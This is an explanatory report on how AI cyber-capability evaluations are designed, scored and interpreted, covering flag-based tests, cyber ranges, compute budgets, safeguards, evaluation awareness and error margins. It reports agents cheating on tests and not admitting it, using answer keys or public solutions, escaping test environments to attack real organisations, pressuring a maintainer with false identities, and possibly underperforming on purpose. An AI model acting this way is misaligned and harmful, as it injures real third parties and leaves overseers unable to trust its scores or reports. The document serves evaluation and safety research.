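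Some tests use flaws in real software instead of invented puzzles. They may require the model to find the flaw or, like ExploitBench, give it the flaw and ask only for an exploit, meaning a working way to take advantage of it. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. Because ExploitBench supplies the flaw, this result doesn't show how good the model is at finding flaws.

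A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers. AISI describes its ranges as chains of attack steps that start once the attacker has some access to the network. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI counts how many steps a model completes, so a failed attempt still provides some information.

| Test | Stages it covers | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
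|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Usually one technique from one stage | The agent can use that technique, if it earned the flag | Whether it can choose and combine techniques in an unfamiliar network |
| Real flaw, given to the model | Part of initial access or of gaining an administrator's powers | The model can turn a known flaw into a working attack | Whether it could find the flaw, and whether real targets have already fixed it |
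| Real flaw, not given | The same, plus the research beforehand | The model can find and exploit a new flaw in this program | Whether the flaw would get an attacker far in a defended organisation |
| Cyber range | Mostly from first access to the objective | The agent can carry through a long attack on this network | Whether it could get in from outside and avoid defenders |

A range resembles a real attack most closely, but its results can be harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI warned that a model may fail because it lacks cyber skills or because it can't keep to a plan over a long attack. A set of short puzzles could help separate these explanations. AISI also treated its range results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it had fewer ranges than tasks. A developer that reports only a range result has therefore shown much more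 about the one or two networks it tested than about networks in general.

### Choosing a task from a threat model

Which of these tests a developer needs depends on the attack it is worried about. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain how to work from the attack to a suitable test. They worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and based their advice on experience of building tests. They did no experiment to check whether the advice leads to better tests.

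The method starts with the decision that the test will inform. In the main example, somebody has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The decision covers the next year and a single jurisdiction, so the evaluators can leave out nuclear plants if the jurisdiction has none.

The second step is to specify the attackers and the circumstances. Gekker and colleagues assume that the decision-maker worries only about insiders, developers who already work on the infrastructure.

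Next, the evaluators look for the critical abilities, those that would help this attacker most. An ability may be critical because it removes a bottleneck, covers the hardest part of the work, or allows attacks on a much larger scale. These insiders can already program and know something about the target, so tests of programming or outside reconnaissance would be of little use. But they may not know how to move through the network while running malicious code, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test lateral movement.

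Finally, the evaluators set the threshold. Malicious code does little harm if basic security software catches it, so one possible threshold is a high probability of moving through the network undetected by standard security products. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result has crossed them. This requires settling any argument about the threshold before the test.

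A realistic test can still be the wrong one for the threat in question. AISI's ranges start inside the network, which suits an insider threat well. But AISI acknowledged in its work on "The Last Ones" that its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent could set off many alerts and still finish, so its success would give the decision-maker almost no evidence about whether it would go undetected. The ranges also don't test whether an outside attacker could get into the network.

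Gekker and colleagues accept that evaluators can't list every threat in advance, and they recommend revising the list as the tests develop. Following their procedure too literally is also risky. The insider in their example doesn't need outside reconnaissance, but the AI system will have other users, and a low score on lateral movement would not make it safe to give them.

### How agents get the flag

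A correct flag is supposed to prove that the agent carried out the attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by examining traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks and recovered 1,056 flags.

For each recovered flag, the researchers' software looked for the first step at which the agent exploited the target and the first place the flag appeared. If the exploit came first and the target then revealed the flag, they counted the flag as backed by a demonstrated exploit. The table shows where the flags came from, with counts calculated from the published shares where necessary.

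| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent's reasoning, in a derivation that human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, with no demonstrated exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A leak within the run, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

The share backed by an exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the benchmarks. It was lowest on Cybench, where agents also recovered the fewest flags, so difficulty alone does not make a test valid.

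In two of the traces, the agent obtained the flag even though the test was broken. A DeepSeek agent could not download the file it was supposed to analyse, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. A Claude agent could not reach its target and found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. Ordinary scoring would count both attempts as successes.

Models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6% when Milner and colleagues required a demonstrated exploit. These figures seem to be percentage points, because the 286 flags recovered without an exploit are about 20% of the 1,435 attempts, in the middle of that range, but 27% of all recovered flags. A typical model's score would thus have fallen from about 74% of challenges solved to about 54%, not to the 59% that a relative drop of 20% would give.

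The strict rule probably goes too far for some challenges. An agent that breaks a cipher by reasoning, without running any code, has still broken it. Counting the 115 confirmed derivations as successes shrinks the average fall to about 12 points. An agent that finds an exposed flag may also be doing what a sensible attacker would do. In that case the designer is at fault, because the challenge does not test the intended technique.

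Requiring an exploit also changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06, or almost no correlation, on the challenges from Hack The Box, a training site. With only six models, however, a few changes of place can lower the correlation a lot. All six models' scores fell by similar amounts, and the size of the drop depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. The study is therefore good evidence that scoring by flags overstates success on these benchmarks, but weak evidence that any particular model takes more shortcuts than the others.

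AI models did most of the judging. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the traces separately, so that neither could favour models from its own company unnoticed. They had no reference solutions, so they had to infer which step, if any, was the exploit. The labels scored 98.3 out of 100 in an audit of how well they fitted the traces, but the auditors were apparently models from the same families as the judges, so the score is less reassuring than it would be from independent auditors.

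The human check is more useful. Without seeing the software's verdicts, security researchers judged 92 flags, about a tenth of those that had not first appeared in an agent's reasoning. They agreed with the software on 93.5% of the demonstrated exploits and 86.7% of the flags with no exploit. These percentages are consistent with 58 of 62 flags and 26 of 30, so a few different judgments would change them noticeably. If the software made mistakes at these rates throughout, the true share of flags backed by an exploit would be about 70% instead of 72.9%. People also reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in the agents' reasoning. The main finding therefore looks fairly reliable, although Milner and colleagues warn that on trivial or faulty challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

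Searching for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag cannot replace going through whole traces. When Milner and colleagues tried it, the search picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and a lucky discovery in another, depending on what came before.

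Shortcuts also occur outside public puzzles. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. So a reviewer should ask whether anyone examined the successful runs, even when the developer wrote its own test and kept it secret.

### Reused and live challenges

Evidence on the size of the contamination problem is mixed. Only 17 flags in the trace study came from memory or an outside source, which might suggest that the problem is small, but results from CTFusion point to a larger one. This 2026 project by Lee, Bae and Yun tests agents on challenges from competitions still under way, so no solutions have been published. Milner and colleagues report that agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, a widely reused set, but only 6.3% of the live ones.

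That is more than twice the success rate on the old challenges. Contamination may not explain all of the difference, because this year's competitions could be harder than earlier ones. But CTFusion also provides more direct evidence of contamination. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

The two studies are compatible, because a trace shows only some kinds of contamination. If an agent remembers the flag itself and submits it, the trace contains no attack. If it remembers how somebody else solved the challenge and repeats those steps, the trace contains a working attack, and the software would probably count it as a demonstrated exploit. Live challenges remove both advantages, but they can't show whether an agent took a shortcut on a badly designed puzzle, so neither method replaces the other.

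How much it matters that a model remembered a solution depends on the claim being made. Many real attackers use published flaws against organisations that haven't installed the fix, so an agent that can look up a known attack and carry it out is dangerous to those organisations. But a remembered solution is no evidence that a model can discover new attacks.

### What evaluators use now that the old tests are full

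By 2026, many cyber tests were saturated. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who said that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered these tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater has a commercial reason to say this because he sells AI-driven security testing, but other evaluators' results also suggest that many tests are saturated.

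Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the OpenAI model's scores on three groups of single-skill tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, so these two groups can't measure any further progress. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model, which is mildly reassuring about well-monitored organisations. An average of the three scores would have hidden how little evasion improved, and evasion is the ability that practice networks most often leave out.

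AISI's ranges became saturated almost as quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. The following month, a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten.

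AISI responded by building harder ranges, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced on 1 December. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. This removes a weakness of earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by working out the route the designers intended. The agent was told only to gain control of the research part of the network.

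GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As a measure of whether a model can finish, then, Zero Energy was already full on the day AISI announced it. The time and cost of a run still separated the two successful models. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zorz gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures also matter for the threat, since almost any criminal could afford $168. (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, has a much shorter time in the headline, which can't describe a typical run.)

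This is strong evidence that a model can plan and complete a long attack by itself, inventing techniques as it goes. It is harder to judge how well the result applies to a real company. Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, an improvement on AISI's earlier ranges, but no staff or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had switched off one family of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the same model should be much less helpful to a member of the public.

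AISI also found that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence about initial access than about the later stages of an attack. The comparison between models should still be valid, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway.

The range may also have been harder to attack than a real network because it had no employees to deceive and no neglected old computers. AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift), so Zero Energy tests only autonomous ability.

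A reviewer should also check what each evaluator means by a "hardened" target, since OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but defeated Zero Energy, which news reports call hardened. These findings don't conflict if the targets had different defences, but a developer could make its model seem safer or more dangerous by choosing which result to quote.

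Evaluators have other ways to avoid a ceiling. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself, and in 2026 it reported that this length was doubling every few months. This measure has no maximum, but it needs a steady supply of longer tasks. OpenAI's expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system also had no ceiling, because nobody knew in advance what there was to find. Constantin reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Classified tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check their quality.

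### When agents act outside the test

Gekker and colleagues describe a dilemma that became much more serious in 2026. Suppose testers give a model flawed code to see whether it can do original research on security weaknesses. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or find a description of it online. Testers can prevent the online search by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have that access, so the test becomes less realistic. If the agent is connected, it may also attack a real system, a danger that Gekker and colleagues did not discuss in this example.

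In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, which used seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to find out the most that the models could do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

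These events are mainly a safety problem, but they also affect what the scores mean. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally treat repeated runs as independent, but if a later agent benefits from an earlier one's work, its success depends partly on the order of the runs. Estimates of how often agents misbehave have the same problem. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions, but this can't be treated as a stable rate when some of the runs influenced others.

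In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. A failure in one of those runs would have been weak evidence about the model's ability. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

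Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal a fictional company's data. The company's invented name matched a real web domain, and the models had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently because they took it for part of the exercise. They got in and reached a database. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

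Irregular doesn't think the break-in at a real site is better evidence of dangerous ability than a simulated attack, because the site lacked several common protections and most leading models would have found it easy. The episode also complicates scoring. An agent that leaves the test to attack an easier target hasn't completed the task, but if it brings back something useful, it may then complete the task for the wrong reason.

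During one of OpenAI's cyber tests in July, a model got out of the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen cites the intrusion as proof that AI can carry out a whole attack in the real world. It does show that one model succeeded against one real company, which no test on a practice range can show. But because the intrusion was an accident, nobody had chosen the target to represent others or counted failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

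*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes. AISI tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. Agents in its cyber ranges used to have internet access by default, but evaluators now have to justify it. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route, which should make the tests more accurate as well as more secure. By 1 October, AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

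The controls need not make a test much less realistic. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, which they can do without being able to contact strangers. Some threats depend more on internet access, and Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on it and a test without it may underestimate them. That argument is fair for tests of attacks on outside organisations, but much weaker for tests of whether a model can find a new software flaw, where a closed environment also keeps the model from looking up the answer.

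Monitoring will be difficult in either case. As Irregular points out, the logs of a cyber test are full of activity that looks like an attack, because the agent is supposed to attack something. Ordinary security software flags nearly all of it. Monitors have to recognise when the agent turns to the wrong target, which in Irregular's tests often happened after hundreds of steps. Evaluators also cannot count on newer models to behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the kind seen in its July incident more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

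## Test conditions and a model's full ability

AISI's July tests were an exercise in elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. A model may fail at a task it could have done if the prompt, tools, number of attempts or computing budget is inadequate. Its score is therefore normally a lower bound on its ability.

A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability only if its successes are genuine. Cheating is the main reason they might not be, since a model that gets the answer by exploiting a fault in the test looks more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

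### One model, two scores

The computing budget alone can change a result greatly. Evaluators usually set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets using a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's horizon on AISI's short cyber tasks from around 40 minutes to around four hours. For the best models, the same change raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

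Small token budgets distort results because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Small budgets can also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

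*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the token budget would determine whether the model was classed as safe or dangerous, yet many reports don't mention the budget. An ordinary criminal could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

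More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens.

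A reviewer needs to see how the score changed as the token budget grew. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, they did not find its limit. If it had levelled off, more tokens would probably not have helped, but the cause may be the set-up rather than the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make the score level off.

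Allowing more attempts can matter as much as allowing more tokens. When Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer, think again and submit another, which improved results on all five benchmarks where they studied it. In one version of the experiment they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they told it only that they had saved the answer.

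Whether it is realistic to give a model feedback during a test depends on the threat. An attacker usually finds out at once whether a cyberattack worked, so feedback is a fair condition for a cyber test. A novice in a laboratory may wait days for a result and then misread it. A biology score that relied on immediate, perfect feedback would overstate how much the model could help that person.

Even the format of a question can change the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a test of social bias can score 99% on the same questions without the answer options. It covers safety scores rather than dangerous abilities, but a nine-point change would be enough to move many models across a threshold.

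### Testing the model or testing its safeguards

Developers need to test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it is able to do, and with them on to learn what it would do for a user of the public version. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that come with the released model. Reports don't always make clear whether the safeguards were on, so readers can easily mistake a high score from an unprotected model for a description of the product, or a low score from a protected one for a measure of what the model is able to do.

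*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions separately from its ability to answer them correctly, then multiplies the two to get an effective score. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions correctly but agrees to answer only 10% of them. Its effective score is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. If someone removes the safeguards and the model answers every question, the score rises to 70%, although the model's ability hasn't changed. In the two model families tested, the gap between scores with and without safeguards was wider for larger models. The paper measured ability with harmless questions, so its estimates could be too high if models are worse at dangerous ones.

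Many tests unintentionally measure willingness along with ability, because they count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 60 right, it scores 42% with refusals counted as wrong and 70% with refusals left out. If human experts average 50%, the scoring method determines whether the model ranks above or below them. Neither score is necessarily right, because the model could have scored anywhere from 42% to 82% had it answered every question, depending on how many of the 40 answers it knew. Readers could work out this range if the number of refusals were published, but to narrow it the developer has to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

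Tests with the safeguards on are still worth running. A company that serves a model from its own computers can reasonably argue that its safeguards make the product safe even though the model itself is dangerous. To support that argument, the company needs evidence from people who try hard to get harmful help from the protected version. A model's refusal of a plainly worded exam question shows very little about how it would respond to such attempts.

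### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused. They then trained two more versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with web access and one in cybersecurity. For biology, they used four of OpenAI's own tests, including a protocol-troubleshooting test, and four of SecureBio's. For cybersecurity, they used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and five small cyber ranges.

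On one biology test, a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored 0.0 because it refused, human experts scored about 20%, and the altered version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing. Much of the apparent gain was therefore ability that the model already had but ordinary test conditions had hidden. The altered version still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that people could already download.

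In the cyber tests, by contrast, extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error. The released model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped because the agent didn't try to use it in 74% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. These zero scores can't show which model is most dangerous, but they are fairly good evidence that none of them could carry out a long attack at the time.

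Testing only the released version would therefore have been badly misleading about biology but roughly right about cybersecurity. OpenAI could learn this only by testing the altered versions, which is a good reason for any developer to do the same before publishing weights. Given these results, a low score from a released open-weight model is also hard to defend as evidence of safety when the report doesn't say how often the model refused.

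The altered versions do not show the worst case, either. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small training datasets, and they note that better ones might have brought out more of the model's ability.

The comparison with other open-weight models errs in the opposite direction. Those models did not get the same extra training, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. A smaller lead would support OpenAI's view that the release added little danger. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like the cause.

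### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can threaten validity even when evaluators set every condition well. If the model behaves differently as a result, its score may not reflect how it behaves for users. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 data sets, in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

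AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions, so the figure does not cover tests of dangerous capabilities. It is also not the share of cases in which the model behaved differently, since a model can consider the possibility and carry on as before.

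Even for alignment tests, little is known about how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic looked at the model's internal workings and judged that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. Anthropic did not report how much behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

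A model's awareness that it is being tested may distort capability tests less than tests of behavior. A driver may slow down because an examiner is in the car, but a student who knows that she is sitting a chemistry exam doesn't know less chemistry. Still, there is some evidence that awareness can affect capability tests, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists them among the tests it threatens.

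*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a question looked like a test item, worked out which test it probably came from, found the answer key and used it, so awareness of the test raised its score. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody measured whether the model did better or worse on those problems, so this figure can't be used to correct a score.

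Awareness also appeared in the AISI cyber test that led to attacks on real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The study doesn't show that the belief raised or lowered the model's measured ability.

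Awareness could also affect capability scores by changing how often models refuse. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. A capability test that counts refusals as failures would record these extra refusals as a lack of ability. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance further, to 12.2%, so the cause may be any wording that raises the stakes rather than recognition of a test.

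A model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test, in which case its score could be far below its ability.

### Which claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues don't try to stop models from recognising tests. They ask which conclusions still hold if a model behaves differently in them. Their measure, the Evaluation Differential, is

ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the model's score under test-like conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> is its score on the same tasks in ordinary use. The table applies their categories to cyber tests.

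| Kind of claim | Example | What happens if the model behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model exploited this flaw | The claim survives for the conditions of the test |
| Bound | The model does at least this well in ordinary use | The claim survives if evaluators know that the test lowers the score |
| Prevalence | The model solves 40% of such tasks in ordinary use | The claim weakens, and the 40% becomes a rough guide |
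| Threshold | The model solves fewer than 30% in ordinary use | The claim may be the reverse of the truth |

A test can seem to support a false claim that a model is below a threshold. For example, a model that scores 25% in the test appears safely below a threshold of 30%. But if it scores ten points lower in tests than in ordinary use, ED is −10 points, and its score in use is 25 − (−10), or 35%, which is above the threshold.

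To show that a model has a dangerous ability, a developer needs an existence claim, that the model can do a given task, and an argument that the task resembles the real danger. Ruling the ability out requires a threshold claim, that the model's full ability falls below a set level. Evaluation awareness therefore most weakens claims that a model is safe, because a model that recognizes a test may underperform. An existence claim can also fail if the model cheated. Opus 4.6 produced correct answers on BrowseComp, but it had the answer key, so it did not show that it could have found them by research.

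Evaluators have to score test-like and ordinary conditions separately, because an average can hide a difference between them. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine one model that always succeeds in tests and never in ordinary use, and another that succeeds half the time in both. If evaluators average equal numbers of test-like and ordinary cases, both models score 50%, no matter how many cases the evaluators run.

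Measuring how test awareness affects a capability score requires a version of each task that looks like ordinary use. This is easy for a web-research question, which the evaluator can put in the middle of a normal conversation. It is much harder for a capture-the-flag task, because people rarely hide flags in computers except as a test. Where no realistic version exists, Vishwarupe and colleagues class the effect as undetermined and treat the capability claim as weakened. This is a sensible default, but it could apply to a large share of cyber evaluations. They also tried their method only on published incidents and did not run the comparison. How much awareness distorts capability scores is still mostly unknown.

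### How much elicitation is enough

Some evaluators think a test should match the effort of a likely attacker, and others think it should exceed it. The case for matching starts from the threat model. If the concern is an amateur with a subscription and a weekend to work, a score that took a team of specialists and a million dollars of computing to obtain is weak evidence of what that person could do. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that results obtained on large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results obtained on small ones about everyone else.

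Some forms of elicitation are also impractical for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag tasks. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not while trying to stay hidden on a company's live network.

Irregular has proposed measuring what an attacker could afford by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 runs cost $10 each and four succeed, each success costs $50. As the budget per run grows, this figure usually falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises as runs with no chance of success use more tokens. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what a criminal trying to keep costs down would pay for each success. It is less useful for an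 attacker who isn't after money and would accept almost any cost.

Developers have reason to test a model with more skill and resources than today's typical attacker has, because nobody knows exactly who the attacker will be. Testers have a few weeks with a model, but its users may have years, in which they will find better prompts, build better tools and pay less for each token. A test that only matches today's attacker will underestimate what later ones can do with the model. OpenAI chose to exceed the typical attacker with gpt-oss, and this is better than matching the attacker when weights are published, because the developer can't recall them.

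It generally seems right to test with more resources than an attacker would have when the claim is that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If the model still fails, both sides should accept the result. Matching the attacker's resources is better suited to estimating how much harm a particular group could do now. If a model succeeds only with exceptional effort, the developer should say so, because that result may justify guarding the weights more closely but not restricting every user.

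Evaluators often don't have to choose a single computing budget in advance. They can run a test up to a large budget and publish the scores at every level below it, so that readers can look up the score for an amateur's budget or a state's. For short cyber tasks, this can be affordable. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of its 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a company that trains leading models. But these scores show only the effect of the computing budget. Better tools could raise all of them, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, so a safety claim meant to last a year needs a margin for tools that nobody has built yet.

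## Statistics, repeated runs and comparisons

Even under well-chosen test conditions, a score depends partly on chance. It depends on which questions are in the test, so a model that scores 50% on one set of biology questions might have scored 60% on another set that the same people wrote to the same brief. Scores also vary between runs, because models normally choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

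### The margin of error

If a model takes a test once, a single formula covers both kinds of luck. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the model's true success rate on questions of that kind:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of questions the model got right and *n* is the number of questions. If the model answers 26 of 52 correctly, *p* is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.25 / 52), or about 0.069. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 50%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

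A margin this wide makes thresholds hard to apply. If the developer's threshold is 60%, the model's interval of 36% to 64% includes it, even though the score itself looks safely below. The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model got 24 or fewer of the 52 questions right, and above 60% only if it got at least 38. Any result from 25 to 37 is inconclusive, and many interesting models will score in that range.

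The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. OpenAI's troubleshooting test has 156 questions about only 52 protocols, and a model that knows a protocol well may get all three questions about it right. The test therefore provides less information than 156 unrelated questions would. At a score of 50%, its margin of error is between 8 and 14 points.

### When every attempt fails

The formula breaks down for a model that never succeeds. With *p* = 0 it gives a standard error of zero, as if ten failures had proved that success was impossible. A better method is to find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures. If *u* is that rate and the model has failed *n* independent attempts, then

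(1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. At any success rate above *u*, a run of *n* failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of attempts, 3 / *n* is a good approximation.

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 90% of tests, but someone who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Whether an upper bound of 26% on the success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker could try and how much harm a single success would cause. A developer that reports "0 of 10" without the bound omits most of the information readers need to judge the risk.

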